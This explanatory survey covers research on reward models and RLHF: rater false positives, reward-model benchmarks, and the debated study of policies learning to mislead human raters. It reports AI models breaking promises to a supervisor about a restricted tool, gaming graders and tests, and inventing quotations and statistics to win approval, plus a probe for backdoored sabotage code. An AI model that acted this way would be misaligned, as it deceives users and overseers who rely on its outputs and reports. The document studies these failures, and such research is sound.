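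*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model that hacks its reward may have learned to skip difficult software tests out of habit, without reasoning about the reward. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as good behaviour earns the highest score.

The two kinds of model can look identical in training, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Putting the claims in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

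In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish its task without it. The researchers compared an early and a late checkpoint from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model:

| Share of promises broken | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what the documents said the grader wanted. On neutral questions of coding style, sensitivity to the grader also tended to grow during training, while preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. Training a different model to cheat on its tasks had a similar effect, raising its sensitivity to the grader on one coding choice from 33 to 86 percentage points.

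The o3 checkpoints came from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, so they are not the released model. The run also differs from the training that Gao and colleagues studied, in which a policy learns from a reward model that predicts approval. A policy can exploit that kind of reward model without representing it, because optimisation makes high-scoring outputs more common. Højmark and colleagues include reward models in their definition of a grader, but the o3 results do not show that optimising against reward models trained on human ratings makes a policy reward-seeking. If such optimisation did, the policy might infer what raters would approve of on unfamiliar tasks and produce a kind of persuasive wrong answer that training had never rewarded.

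## How to measure whether low-quality outputs are favoured

Wu's experiments with corrupted labels showed that learned reward can rise without any gain in quality. To find out whether training favours low-quality outputs, a developer has to measure the raters, the reward model and the trained policy separately, because a bias in one may be weaker, stronger or absent in the next.

### Three measures

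| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Do raters favour worse outputs? | Approval rates for right and wrong outputs, according to gold labels |
| Does the reward model favour them? | Reward gap between wrong and right outputs for the same prompt |
| Does the trained policy produce more of them? | True quality of its outputs as optimisation strength rises |

A gold label is a trusted judgment of an output's true quality. With gold labels, a developer can calculate the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve. The developer can then compare this rate with the approval rate for right outputs to see which kind raters favour. Raters who approve 30% of wrong outputs and 80% of right ones make many mistakes but still favour right outputs. If they approved only 25% of the right ones, they would favour wrong outputs.

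Overall agreement with gold labels can hide missed errors when most outputs are right. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) used answers to search-engine queries, 86.86% of which were correct. A rater who approved every answer would agree with the gold labels 87% of the time but miss every error, giving a false positive rate of 100%. The researchers therefore scored reward models on how well they found incorrect sentences. The best model's F1 score was only 0.34, where 1 would mean finding every incorrect sentence with no false alarms.

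Matched outputs differ as little as possible apart from the error, so they show whether the error itself changes the reward model's score. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model scored a correct explanation 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong explanation scored 4.66. At β = 1, this 0.18-point lead over the correct explanation would increase the longer wrong one's relative probability by about 20%.

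Naturally sampled outputs show what the policy's wrong answers are like, including their length and tone. The gap on these outputs predicts the effect of weak optimisation, which the gap on matched outputs can't do. The two measurements can even give opposite results. For example, the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised padding but scored longer outputs higher overall.

To measure the policy, a developer needs gold labels for its outputs at several optimisation strengths, on the same prompts, with the starting model as the baseline. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) tracked true and learned reward under best-of-N sampling as N rose from 1 to 1,024 in ten doublings. Reward hacking consistently occurred at large N. A test that stopped at N = 4 would have covered only the first two doublings.

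### Why the false positive rate can rise as outputs improve

The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct, is the primary result of the main human experiment on whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. But this rate can rise simply because training removes the errors that raters would have caught.

Suppose 60 of a model's 100 outputs are wrong. Forty of these are obviously wrong, and raters approve 10% of them. The other 20 are subtly wrong, and raters approve 70% of them. Training then corrects 30 of the obviously wrong outputs and changes nothing else. The last row of the table assumes that raters approve 80% of correct outputs.

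| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously wrong | 40, of which 4 approved | 10, of which 1 approved |
| Subtly wrong | 20, of which 14 approved | 20, of which 14 approved |
| All wrong outputs | 60, of which 18 approved | 30, of which 15 approved |
| False positive rate | 30% | 50% |
| Share of approved outputs that are wrong | 36% | 21% |

The false positive rate rises from 30% to 50% because subtle errors now make up two thirds of the remaining errors, up from one third before. No output has become more deceptive. Raters approve fewer wrong outputs than before, and an approved output is more likely to be right.

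One way to correct for this is to compare only questions that the model answers wrongly both before and after training. If some questions always produce obvious errors and others always produce subtle ones, the correction works perfectly. In the example, the model answers 30 questions wrongly both times, and raters approve 15 of the wrong answers each time, so the approval rate is 50% before and after training.

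The correction can fail completely if the model sometimes makes an obvious error and sometimes a subtle one on the same question. Suppose that on every question, the starting model has a 40% chance of an obvious error and a 20% chance of a subtle one, and training reduces only the chance of an obvious error, to 10%. Among questions answered wrongly both before and after training, the share of errors that are subtle rises from a third to two thirds. The false positive rate on these questions therefore rises from 30% to 50%, as it did without the correction. Drawing several outputs per question would show how much the kind of error varies.

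Restricting the comparison to the same questions also leaves out those the model used to answer correctly, so it would not count any right answers that training turned into persuasive wrong ones.

Even a real increase in subtle errors on the same questions has more than one possible cause. A program that used to crash may now run but give wrong results on rare inputs. This error is harder to find, but it may appear because the policy got better at programming rather than because training rewarded persuasion. To separate these causes, researchers can compare the policy with one that reached the same accuracy without training on raters' approval. They can also report the share of all outputs that are both wrong and approved, which falls from 18% to 15% in the example.

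### What reward-model benchmarks test

Reward-model benchmarks pair prompts with outputs of known quality and count how often a reward model scores the best output highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from people's conversations with chatbots. Most prompts come with one right output and three wrong ones, so random guessing would pick the right one 25% of the time.

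The benchmark covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties, which are questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." For ties, the reward model should score every right answer above the wrong ones, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones. The highest-scoring reward model listed in the paper reached 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

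Malik and colleagues took the factual labels from two language models and used an output only if their labels matched. They spot-checked the results, but an error that both models missed could still enter the benchmark as a correct answer. Such a benchmark may therefore under-represent the errors that are hardest to detect.

RM-Bench tests whether style can outweigh correctness. Each right and wrong output appears in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons. The right output has the more elaborate style in easy comparisons, the styles match in normal ones, and the wrong output is more elaborate in hard ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that relies on length or formatting scores well on easy pairs but poorly on hard ones.

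| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The first model has the highest average but does worse than guessing on hard pairs, picking the right output only 28.4% of the time in mathematics and 30.7% in code. The third model has a lower average because it does badly on easy pairs, but it is much better at rejecting an elaborate wrong answer. A developer worried about polished errors would learn more from the hard column than from the average.

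In RM-Bench's chat category, right and wrong outputs with the same nominal style can still differ in length. The detailed wrong outputs average 406 tokens and the detailed right ones 351, so a reward model that scores longer outputs higher would be somewhat biased towards the wrong ones.

### Why high accuracy can hide the errors that selection finds

Pairwise accuracy weights every comparison equally, whereas selection depends mainly on the highest scores. Suppose 40% of a model's outputs are right, and the reward model scores 1% of the wrong outputs above every right one and the rest below every right one. Its accuracy on pairs of right and wrong outputs is 99%, and it would pick the right output from a set of one right and three wrong about 97% of the time.

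Best-of-16 with this reward model returns a wrong output 9% of the time, compared with 60% for a single draw. But the badly misjudged outputs make up 0.6% of all outputs, so best-of-256 has a 79% chance of drawing at least one and returning it, which is worse than choosing at random. The benchmark score would be the same if the 1% of mistakes involved outputs with middling scores, which selection from many draws would hardly ever choose.

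A test with more outputs per prompt is stricter. Zhou and Li tested how well reward models judge whether outputs fit a requested style. The best model picked the better of two outputs 70% of the time, but the best of four only about 49% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, the second figure would have been 34%. A test with four outputs per prompt still provides little information about the top 1% of scores.

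*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring a reward model by its pairwise win-rate error, which counts a reversed ranking as a full error and a tie in only one of the two rankings as half an error. This suits comparison data, which may determine an order but no meaningful scores. But the measure is an average, like accuracy, so it would be very small for the dangerous reward model above.

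Malik and colleagues tested how well benchmark scores predict results in practice by using 113 reward models to choose among 16 outputs from the same policy on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and its average result was 0.87. This is good evidence that the benchmark predicts results when a reward model chooses among a moderate number of outputs, but the evidence doesn't extend to choosing among hundreds.

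Benchmark scores predicted policy quality less well for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. Those scoring between 49.8% and 68.5% on the benchmark all produced similarly good policies, as long as they came from the same line of models as the policy and had learned from similar kinds of prompts. Otherwise, results dropped sharply, even for some of the benchmark's top scorers. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each setup, so their figures would not show a later decline in quality.

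Other benchmarks predict less well. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and PPO results, but they used only four reward models, and the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual preferences, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, and two rival benchmarks did worse.

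### What makes a reward model a good teacher

Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, but policy training depends on this distance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the learned reward across a policy's outputs for the same prompt. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, training gets little signal about which outputs to favour.

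The training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to 1 / (reward variance)^(1/3). If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. A reward model can therefore rank every output correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow if its scores are too close together. Training can also be fast with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided it gives one good output a much higher score than all the others.

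To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the standard of true quality. Some reward models learned from the starting policy's outputs, some from outputs in a public dataset, and others from a mixture of the two. They also made a reward model that ranked outputs perfectly but had compressed scores. The table shows four of the reward models, with their scores adjusted to a common scale.

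| Source of training pairs | Reward variance | Accuracy on policy's outputs | Accuracy on dataset outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half policy, half dataset | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Dataset only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| None (perfect ranking, compressed scores) | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect ranker raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset. The negative correlation is partly due to including the artificial perfect ranker, and the researchers say that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with the gain. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

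High variance in a reward model's scores speeds up training toward whatever the model rewards, including mistakes. In another experiment, a public reward model called RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy. The scores it gave rose the most during training, but because it was inaccurate, true quality didn't rise to match.

The experiment also shows why accuracy on a public dataset can mislead. The model trained only on the dataset was more accurate on it than the one trained on the policy's outputs (76% against 63%), but less accurate on the policy's outputs. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. This fits the more general finding that accuracy on a fixed test can rise while the trained policies get worse.

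Best-of-N is an exception to the rule about variance. It selects outputs by rank, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however close together its scores are.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* adjusts accuracy to ignore mistakes that are unlikely to affect training. If the reward model scores a bad output above a good one but below the policy's current average, training generally won't make the bad output more common, so the mistake isn't counted. But in tests with 13 reward models and four policies, the adjusted measure's correlation with the gain in true quality stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

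### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

If an AI judge writes an explanation before its verdict, evaluators can also check whether its stated reason is sound. A judge that picks the right output because of a superficial feature may fail once the policy learns to add that feature to wrong outputs.

A judge can often reach the correct verdict by guessing, since a comparison has only two possible answers. A judge that understands half the pairs and guesses on the rest will be right 75% of the time, but a third of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' explanations with those of human annotators. The paper summarises the share of correct verdicts with flawed explanations as 20% to 30%, although the figures for the models it names range from 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 44% for a 7-billion-parameter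 judge.

In one example, a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It calls both factually correct and picks the one with the better structure. The human annotator preferred the same answer, but because the other contained historical errors. If the answer with errors had been better organised, the judge's reasoning would have led to the wrong verdict.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure how many of the experts' reasons a judge finds. They split each expert's explanation into separate points, ask the judge for a fixed number of reasons, and match each reason to at most one point. The average share of points matched is the judge's rationale consistency. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best models reached only about 0.4.

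One task asked for advertisements of no more than 100 characters. Both judges chose the right response. o3 checked the lengths and found that the other response broke the limit. o3-mini instead gave credit for emoji and for a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters. A policy trained against such a judge could earn reward by adding the heading without obeying the limit.

Training a judge only on correct verdicts reduced its rationale consistency to 25%. When training also rewarded matching reasons, consistency reached 37%. The judge trained on both scored 87.1% on RM-Bench, well above the best result of 2024. Policies trained with it also did better on a separate chatbot benchmark, which suggests that better reasons have practical value.

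Both studies use human explanations as the standard, so a judge that finds a real error the annotator missed gets no credit for it. A written explanation may also differ from what determined the verdict. An ordinary reward model gives only a score, with no explanation to inspect, so a developer has to rely on matched outputs.

### Measuring without gold labels

When no gold labels exist, researchers can plant a known mistake in an output believed to be right, then check whether raters catch it or a reward model scores the output lower. Dividing the number of natural errors raters find by the share of planted errors they catch also gives a rough estimate of the total number of natural errors. If raters catch 60 of 100 planted errors and find 30 natural ones, the outputs probably contain about 50 natural errors, provided that both kinds are equally hard to find. But if natural errors are harder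 to find and raters catch only 30% of them, the true number is 100.

When researchers test a judge on errors they planted, the results depend heavily on the kind of error. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) contains 250 pairs of formal mathematical proofs, with errors introduced in five ways. When judging proofs one at a time, Claude Opus 4.5 was 52% accurate on minimal changes and 70% accurate on forced mistakes. Tests with planted errors also don't measure how often a trained policy makes mistakes of its own, and a policy may learn kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

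Experts can later review the outputs the policy naturally produces. Ma and colleagues had one annotator check whether each sentence agreed with supporting documents, then had another use web searches and specialist databases to check whether it was true. In their example, the claim that George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949 seems to agree with a document that gives 1949 as the publication date, but he wrote the novel in 1948. A rater who only compared the claim with the document could easily approve it.

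Expert review is expensive, so it usually covers only a sample. If experts review only approved outputs, they can estimate the share of approved outputs that are wrong, but not the false positive rate, which also requires the number of wrong outputs that raters rejected. The second annotator in this procedure saw the first one's label, which could have influenced the verdict. Experts will also miss some errors.

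A third approach is to choose tasks that experts can check but raters can't. Raters might judge programs without running them, for example, while researchers run hidden tests. The tests give every output a gold label, so researchers can measure the raters, reward model and policy on the same task. These labels are only as accurate as the checks, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* notes that tests for code are inherently incomplete.

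Applying the result elsewhere is harder, because raters who can't run a program may miss different errors from experts judging a research plan that nobody can yet test. Such an experiment can show that training on approval rewards hidden errors under known conditions, but it can't establish the error rate for work that experts can't check.

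## Do trained models become better at convincing raters of wrong answers?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reading questions and programming problems with known answers. They found that training on approval led raters to accept more of a policy's wrong answers, although nobody had designed the training to mislead. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) cites the result as evidence about standard RLHF. But a later analysis of the code found that the policy and the reward model were trained without information they needed, and researchers now disagree about what the result means.

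### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading questions come from QuALITY, a dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two answer options for each question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The policy had to choose one and argue for it. Gold labels came from three to five people who worked without a time limit.

The programming problems come from APPS, a set of algorithmic exercises. They have an average of 34 unit tests each, which run a program on a given input and check the result. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

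Wen and colleagues used three rewards:

- *Task-specific reward for questions*: a reward model learned from 8,525 examples of people judging answers and arguments, taken from an earlier study of AI debate.
- *General reward for questions*: a reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena.
- *Programming reward*: a program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. There was no learned reward model, because too few human judgments of programs were available.

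The programming reward was meant to imitate raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. It correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

The starting models were Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with 7 billion parameters and already trained to imitate example answers. PPO then trained them to earn higher rewards.

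For the human study, the researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelance platform Upwork to judge answers. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Raters had three minutes per answer, with the passage available, or ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on an answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. For each verdict on a program, they earned between $1 and $9, depending on correctness and confidence.

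The study used 250 questions from each dataset. Raters did not know which model had written an output, and no rater judged the same question twice. Raters gave their confidence that the output was correct in steps of 25%, and the study counted anything above 50% as approval.

| Measure | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
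| Change in correctness | almost none | −1.8 points | almost none |
| Rater error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The first three rows also show how many more wrong outputs raters approved. The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong but approved plus the share that are right but rejected. Approval minus correctness is the difference between the same two shares. The share that is wrong but approved therefore changes by

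½ × (change in approval − change in correctness + change in error rate).

With the general reward, this is ½ × (9.4 + 1.8 + 7.4) = 9.3 points, so almost the whole rise in approval went to wrong answers. For programming, the figure is about 14 points. With the task-specific reward, it is about 11 points, and raters also rejected right answers more often, by about 5 points. Their final error rate was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

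Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only for questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, because the rate can rise when training merely removes obvious errors. This works well for the reading questions, which have two options, so both wrong answers must be the same option and only the argument can differ. In programming, however, the two wrong programs may contain different errors.

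The sampling procedure implies about 100 such questions per setting. If the judgments are independent, chance would typically shift the difference between two such rates by about 7 points, so rises of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be luck. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two question settings and for 90% in programming, so a few gullible raters don't explain the rises. Raters also put at least as much effort into checking the trained policy's output. They used the full three minutes on answers from both models and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, against 540).

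As a control, the researchers trained policies on true correctness and had raters judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. Raters were often unsure about the reading answers because this reward did not improve the arguments. On programming, their confidence became a better predictor of correctness. These results suggest that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the rise in false positives.

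### How the wrong answers persuaded

Both the starting model and the trained policy invented evidence, but the trained policy's was more convincing. For example, on a question about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained policy chose the wrong option, that publishers would gain money, and supported it with made-up quotations full of statistics about the British and American economies. One rater agreed with the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

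The trained policy also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments were more consistent than those of the starting model, which sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained policy's mistakes about cause and effect were also subtler.

In programming, the trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs usually failed the first test. In one case, the trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's, but only the trained policy's program deceived the rater.

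The trained policy's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Raters who could not follow the logic had to rely on their own simple tests. The trained policy also avoided some mistakes that raters look for first. In one problem, the program must decide whether a cinema clerk can give change to everyone in a queue. A rater quickly rejected the starting model's program because it could look for a customer before the start of the queue. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but it did not have this error and passed five of the rater's tests.

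A reward for passing two simple tests favours programs that handle simple cases, and raters who write simple tests will approve of such programs.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had almost perfectly (99.3% AUC) detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs when a trigger appeared. Their probe did little better than guessing on the policy trained with the imperfect reward.

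### What the training left out

As a first step toward extending the experiment, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran its code on the reading questions with the general reward. As in the original, learned reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B depending on the policy, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

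A policy that ignores the question and repeats one letter will be right about half the time, which is close to the accuracy in the original experiment. Chandna and colleagues traced this behaviour to missing information:

- *The reward models never received the story.* They scored an argument from the question, the two options and the argument itself, so they couldn't check a claim or a quotation.
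- *The policy received only the start of the story.* The code cut the input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. GPT-4o judged that the shortened text was not enough to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases.
- *The code also cut programming problems.* About 30% to 35% of the descriptions exceeded the limit of 384 tokens. Programs had the same limit, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read.

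If neither the policy nor the reward model can tell which option is right, optimisation can improve little except how convincing the argument sounds. In that case, the flat accuracy is weak evidence about whether RLHF would favour persuasion over correctness when the policy could achieve both.

Accuracy on the reading questions did rise in the control run, where the reward was true correctness, which somewhat complicates this explanation. If that run used the same shortened stories, the stories or the wording of the options must have contained some useful clues, but the reward models did little to reward the policy for using them.

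The missing information matters less for programming, where the reward came from running the code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the shortened inputs explained most of the effect there. But the programming experiment had no reward model fitted to human choices, which makes it the experiment least like ordinary RLHF.

In their critique, Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading outputs, and that optimising for users' feedback has caused this in deployed products, as the GPT-4o update illustrates. But they doubt that this experiment shows how often it happens when paid annotators supply the feedback.

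### The corrected run

To test their explanation, Chandna and colleagues trained a new policy with the general reward, giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which could read the longer inputs. They also asked the policy to reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's story and again gave the reward model no story.

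| Run | Story | Model and prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shortened for policy, withheld from reward model | Original | about 52% to 50% |
| Missing context restored | Shortened for policy, withheld from reward model | New | stayed near chance |
| Corrected | Full for both | New | 49% to 72% |

The last two rows differ only in access to the story, so they show that the missing text prevented most of the learning. Learning the format can't explain the corrected run's final accuracy of 72%, but it may account for some of the improvement. That run's training curve starts at 36%, well below the 50% expected by chance with two options, probably because some outputs ran out of space before giving an answer.

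The first two rows show a different result for reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define here as a rise in learned reward together with a fall in accuracy. Reward hacking did not return when they removed the story again, so in their setup the missing context was not enough to cause it. The change of model, the new prompts or both must have made the difference, but they did not test the two separately. In their summary, they nevertheless attribute the original hacking entirely to the missing information, which their results don't support. There is better support for their more cautious conclusion that the effect is fragile, because it disappeared after a change of model and modest changes to the prompts.

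Their definition is also narrower than the usual one, which includes cases where learned reward rises while accuracy stays flat. In the original general-reward setting, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, and the main evidence was the much larger rise in false positives. Training could make a model's wrong arguments more convincing even if accuracy stays near chance.

Chandna and colleagues did not run a human study, which is the only way to show whether training made the model better at convincing raters of wrong answers. They argue that a policy would have to exploit the reward model before it could exploit people. That makes a large effect on raters less likely in the corrected run, but a model's accuracy can rise while its remaining errors become more persuasive.

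Suppose the false positive rate in the corrected run rose as it did in the original, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Before training, 51% of answers are wrong, and raters wrongly approve 24% of all answers. After training, those figures are 28% and 20%. Users would meet fewer convincing errors, but each error would be harder to catch. The corrected run shows that accuracy can improve greatly under this kind of training, but it doesn't show whether the false positive rate would rise.

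The critics also reran only one of the three settings, because each corrected run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days and they had a small academic budget. They expect the task-specific reward to have the same problem, since its reward model also had no access to the story, but they did not retrain it. For programming, they checked the lengths of problems and solutions but did not train a corrected policy.

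### Does missing information imitate a hurried rater?

Wen and colleagues say in a reply included in the LessWrong forum copy of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose. They argue that real raters lack the time to check every answer against a long text, and that earlier research on supervising AI also used judges who could not read the whole passage. They add that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies, unlike the leading laboratories, may lack the computing power to train on long ones.

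A reward model without the story is only partly comparable to a hurried rater. Someone reading 250 words a minute would get through only about a fifth of a typical QuALITY passage in three minutes, but could still search for a quotation or read the paragraph that matters. The reward model can't detect even a completely invented quotation, and invented evidence was one of the main ways the trained policy persuaded raters. The judges in the earlier research had a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine, and some also heard both sides of a debate.

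The labels raise a similar difficulty. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, and the Chatbot Arena users were judging outputs for their own prompts. Neither group had the passage and three minutes to check an answer, as the raters in the final study did. The most informative part of the result is that training against a reward model without the passage made the policy mislead these raters more often, even though they had the passage.

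Wen and colleagues also defend calling the deception unintended. They neither asked the policy to deceive nor directly rewarded deception, and they argue that a flawed reward doesn't make every resulting failure intentional. This seems fair, but their reply describes the experiment as a model organism, meaning a failure that researchers produce under chosen conditions to study it. The original paper says that the behaviour emerged from "standard, innocuous practices" and contrasts its method with studies that use rewards designed to be hacked. Readers would not expect from that description that the reward model lacked the text it was judging.

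An appendix to the paper lists what each stage of training received, and the story is not listed for either the reward model or the policy. Chandna and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that the paper never mentions the limited information. But the appendix doesn't discuss the omission or reveal that the policy received a shortened story.

The corrected run has the opposite weakness, because its reward model had much more help than a rater with three minutes would have. It received the whole story, instructions to judge correctness, and markers showing which quotations were genuine. Most paid annotators can check more than the judge in the original run, which could check almost nothing, but less than the one in the corrected run.

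### Related studies of persuasion

Other studies from 2025 help separate the effects of a model's answer, its argument and its training. *Confirmation bias* (2025) measured how people's beliefs changed after they interacted with a language model. People's accuracy rose from 56% to 69%, but they also moved towards the model's guess when it was wrong. On average, their odds on the model's guess were multiplied by about 2.2 when it was wrong and about 4.5 when it was right. Someone who started out 50% confident in the model's guess would end up 69% confident if it was wrong and 82% confident if it was right.

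Showing people the model's arguments did not significantly change their accuracy or their movement towards wrong guesses, so much of a wrong answer's influence may come from the answer alone. This would help explain how high the false positive rates were that Wen and colleagues measured on reading questions, but not why they rose after training, because the starting model and the trained policy gave the same wrong answers. The two findings are compatible if most arguments add little but optimisation produces unusually effective ones.

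*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared models with humans at truthful and deceptive persuasion. Truthful persuasion raised people's accuracy above the baseline and deceptive persuasion lowered it, and models had somewhat larger effects than humans in both directions. The study shows that models can lead people to wrong answers when given that task, but it does not test whether training on preferences makes them do it unprompted.

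*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to answering that question by comparing a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. When tested on advising shoppers, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). This is evidence that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together. But a count of misleading phrases doesn't show how many people would believe a particular false answer.

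People may also prefer a trained model's reasoning because it is better. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), 20 volunteers compared explanations of how people choose between risky options and judged the trained model's reasoning more reasonable than the starting model's in 61.5% of trials. That figure covers all the explanations together, so the preference could reflect better reasoning, more persuasive writing or both.

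### Separating missing information from rater error

A decisive experiment would change what the labels are based on and keep everything else the same. Researchers could train three policies from one starting model, with identical prompts and the full story, using rewards from three sources:

| Condition | Raters who supply the labels | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No story | See only the question, options and argument | Receives the same |
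| Hurried | Have the story and three minutes | Receives the full story |
| Careful | Have the story and no time limit | Receives the full story |

As a control, researchers would add a fourth policy rewarded for true correctness, and they would compare all four at similar accuracy. New raters, given the story and three minutes, would judge wrong answers from every policy and from the starting model without knowing which model wrote each answer.

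If the false positive rate rose only in the condition with no story, missing information would explain the effect. If it rose in the hurried condition but not the careful one, that would show that ordinary rater error is enough to cause it, even when the policy and the reward model have everything they need. If it rose equally in all three conditions but not for the fourth policy, the likely cause would be something that even careful raters reward, such as fluent and confident argument. Repeating the training while giving the policy a shortened story would show whether a policy that cannot find the answer learns to persuade instead.

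To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 45% to 55%, the study would need about 390 wrong answers from each model, roughly four times as many as Wen and colleagues had in the original. A model that is right 72% of the time would have to answer about 1,400 questions to produce that many.

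## Helping raters check, and replacing them

Besides giving hurried raters more time, developers can show them critiques that list possible errors, stage a debate in which two models argue for opposite answers, or train a model to write answers that are easier to check. They can also replace raters with an AI judge, a rubric or an automatic test. Any of these methods may correct human errors, but each adds a component with its own errors, which a policy can learn to exploit. To test a method fully, developers therefore need to train a policy on the improved ratings and measure the policy's true quality. The best-known experiments on critiques and debate collected ratings but did not train a policy on them.

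### Critiques written by a model

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model to point out flaws in summaries. Each summary answered a question about a text, such as what a story's setting was. Raters got the text and the summary and had to list every flaw they could find. Some also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or edit.

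With this help, raters found flaws in 78% of model-written summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. They may have become more accurate, or merely more willing to believe a complaint. To find out which, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-notice flaw. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the critiques valid when raters had help and 73% when they did not.

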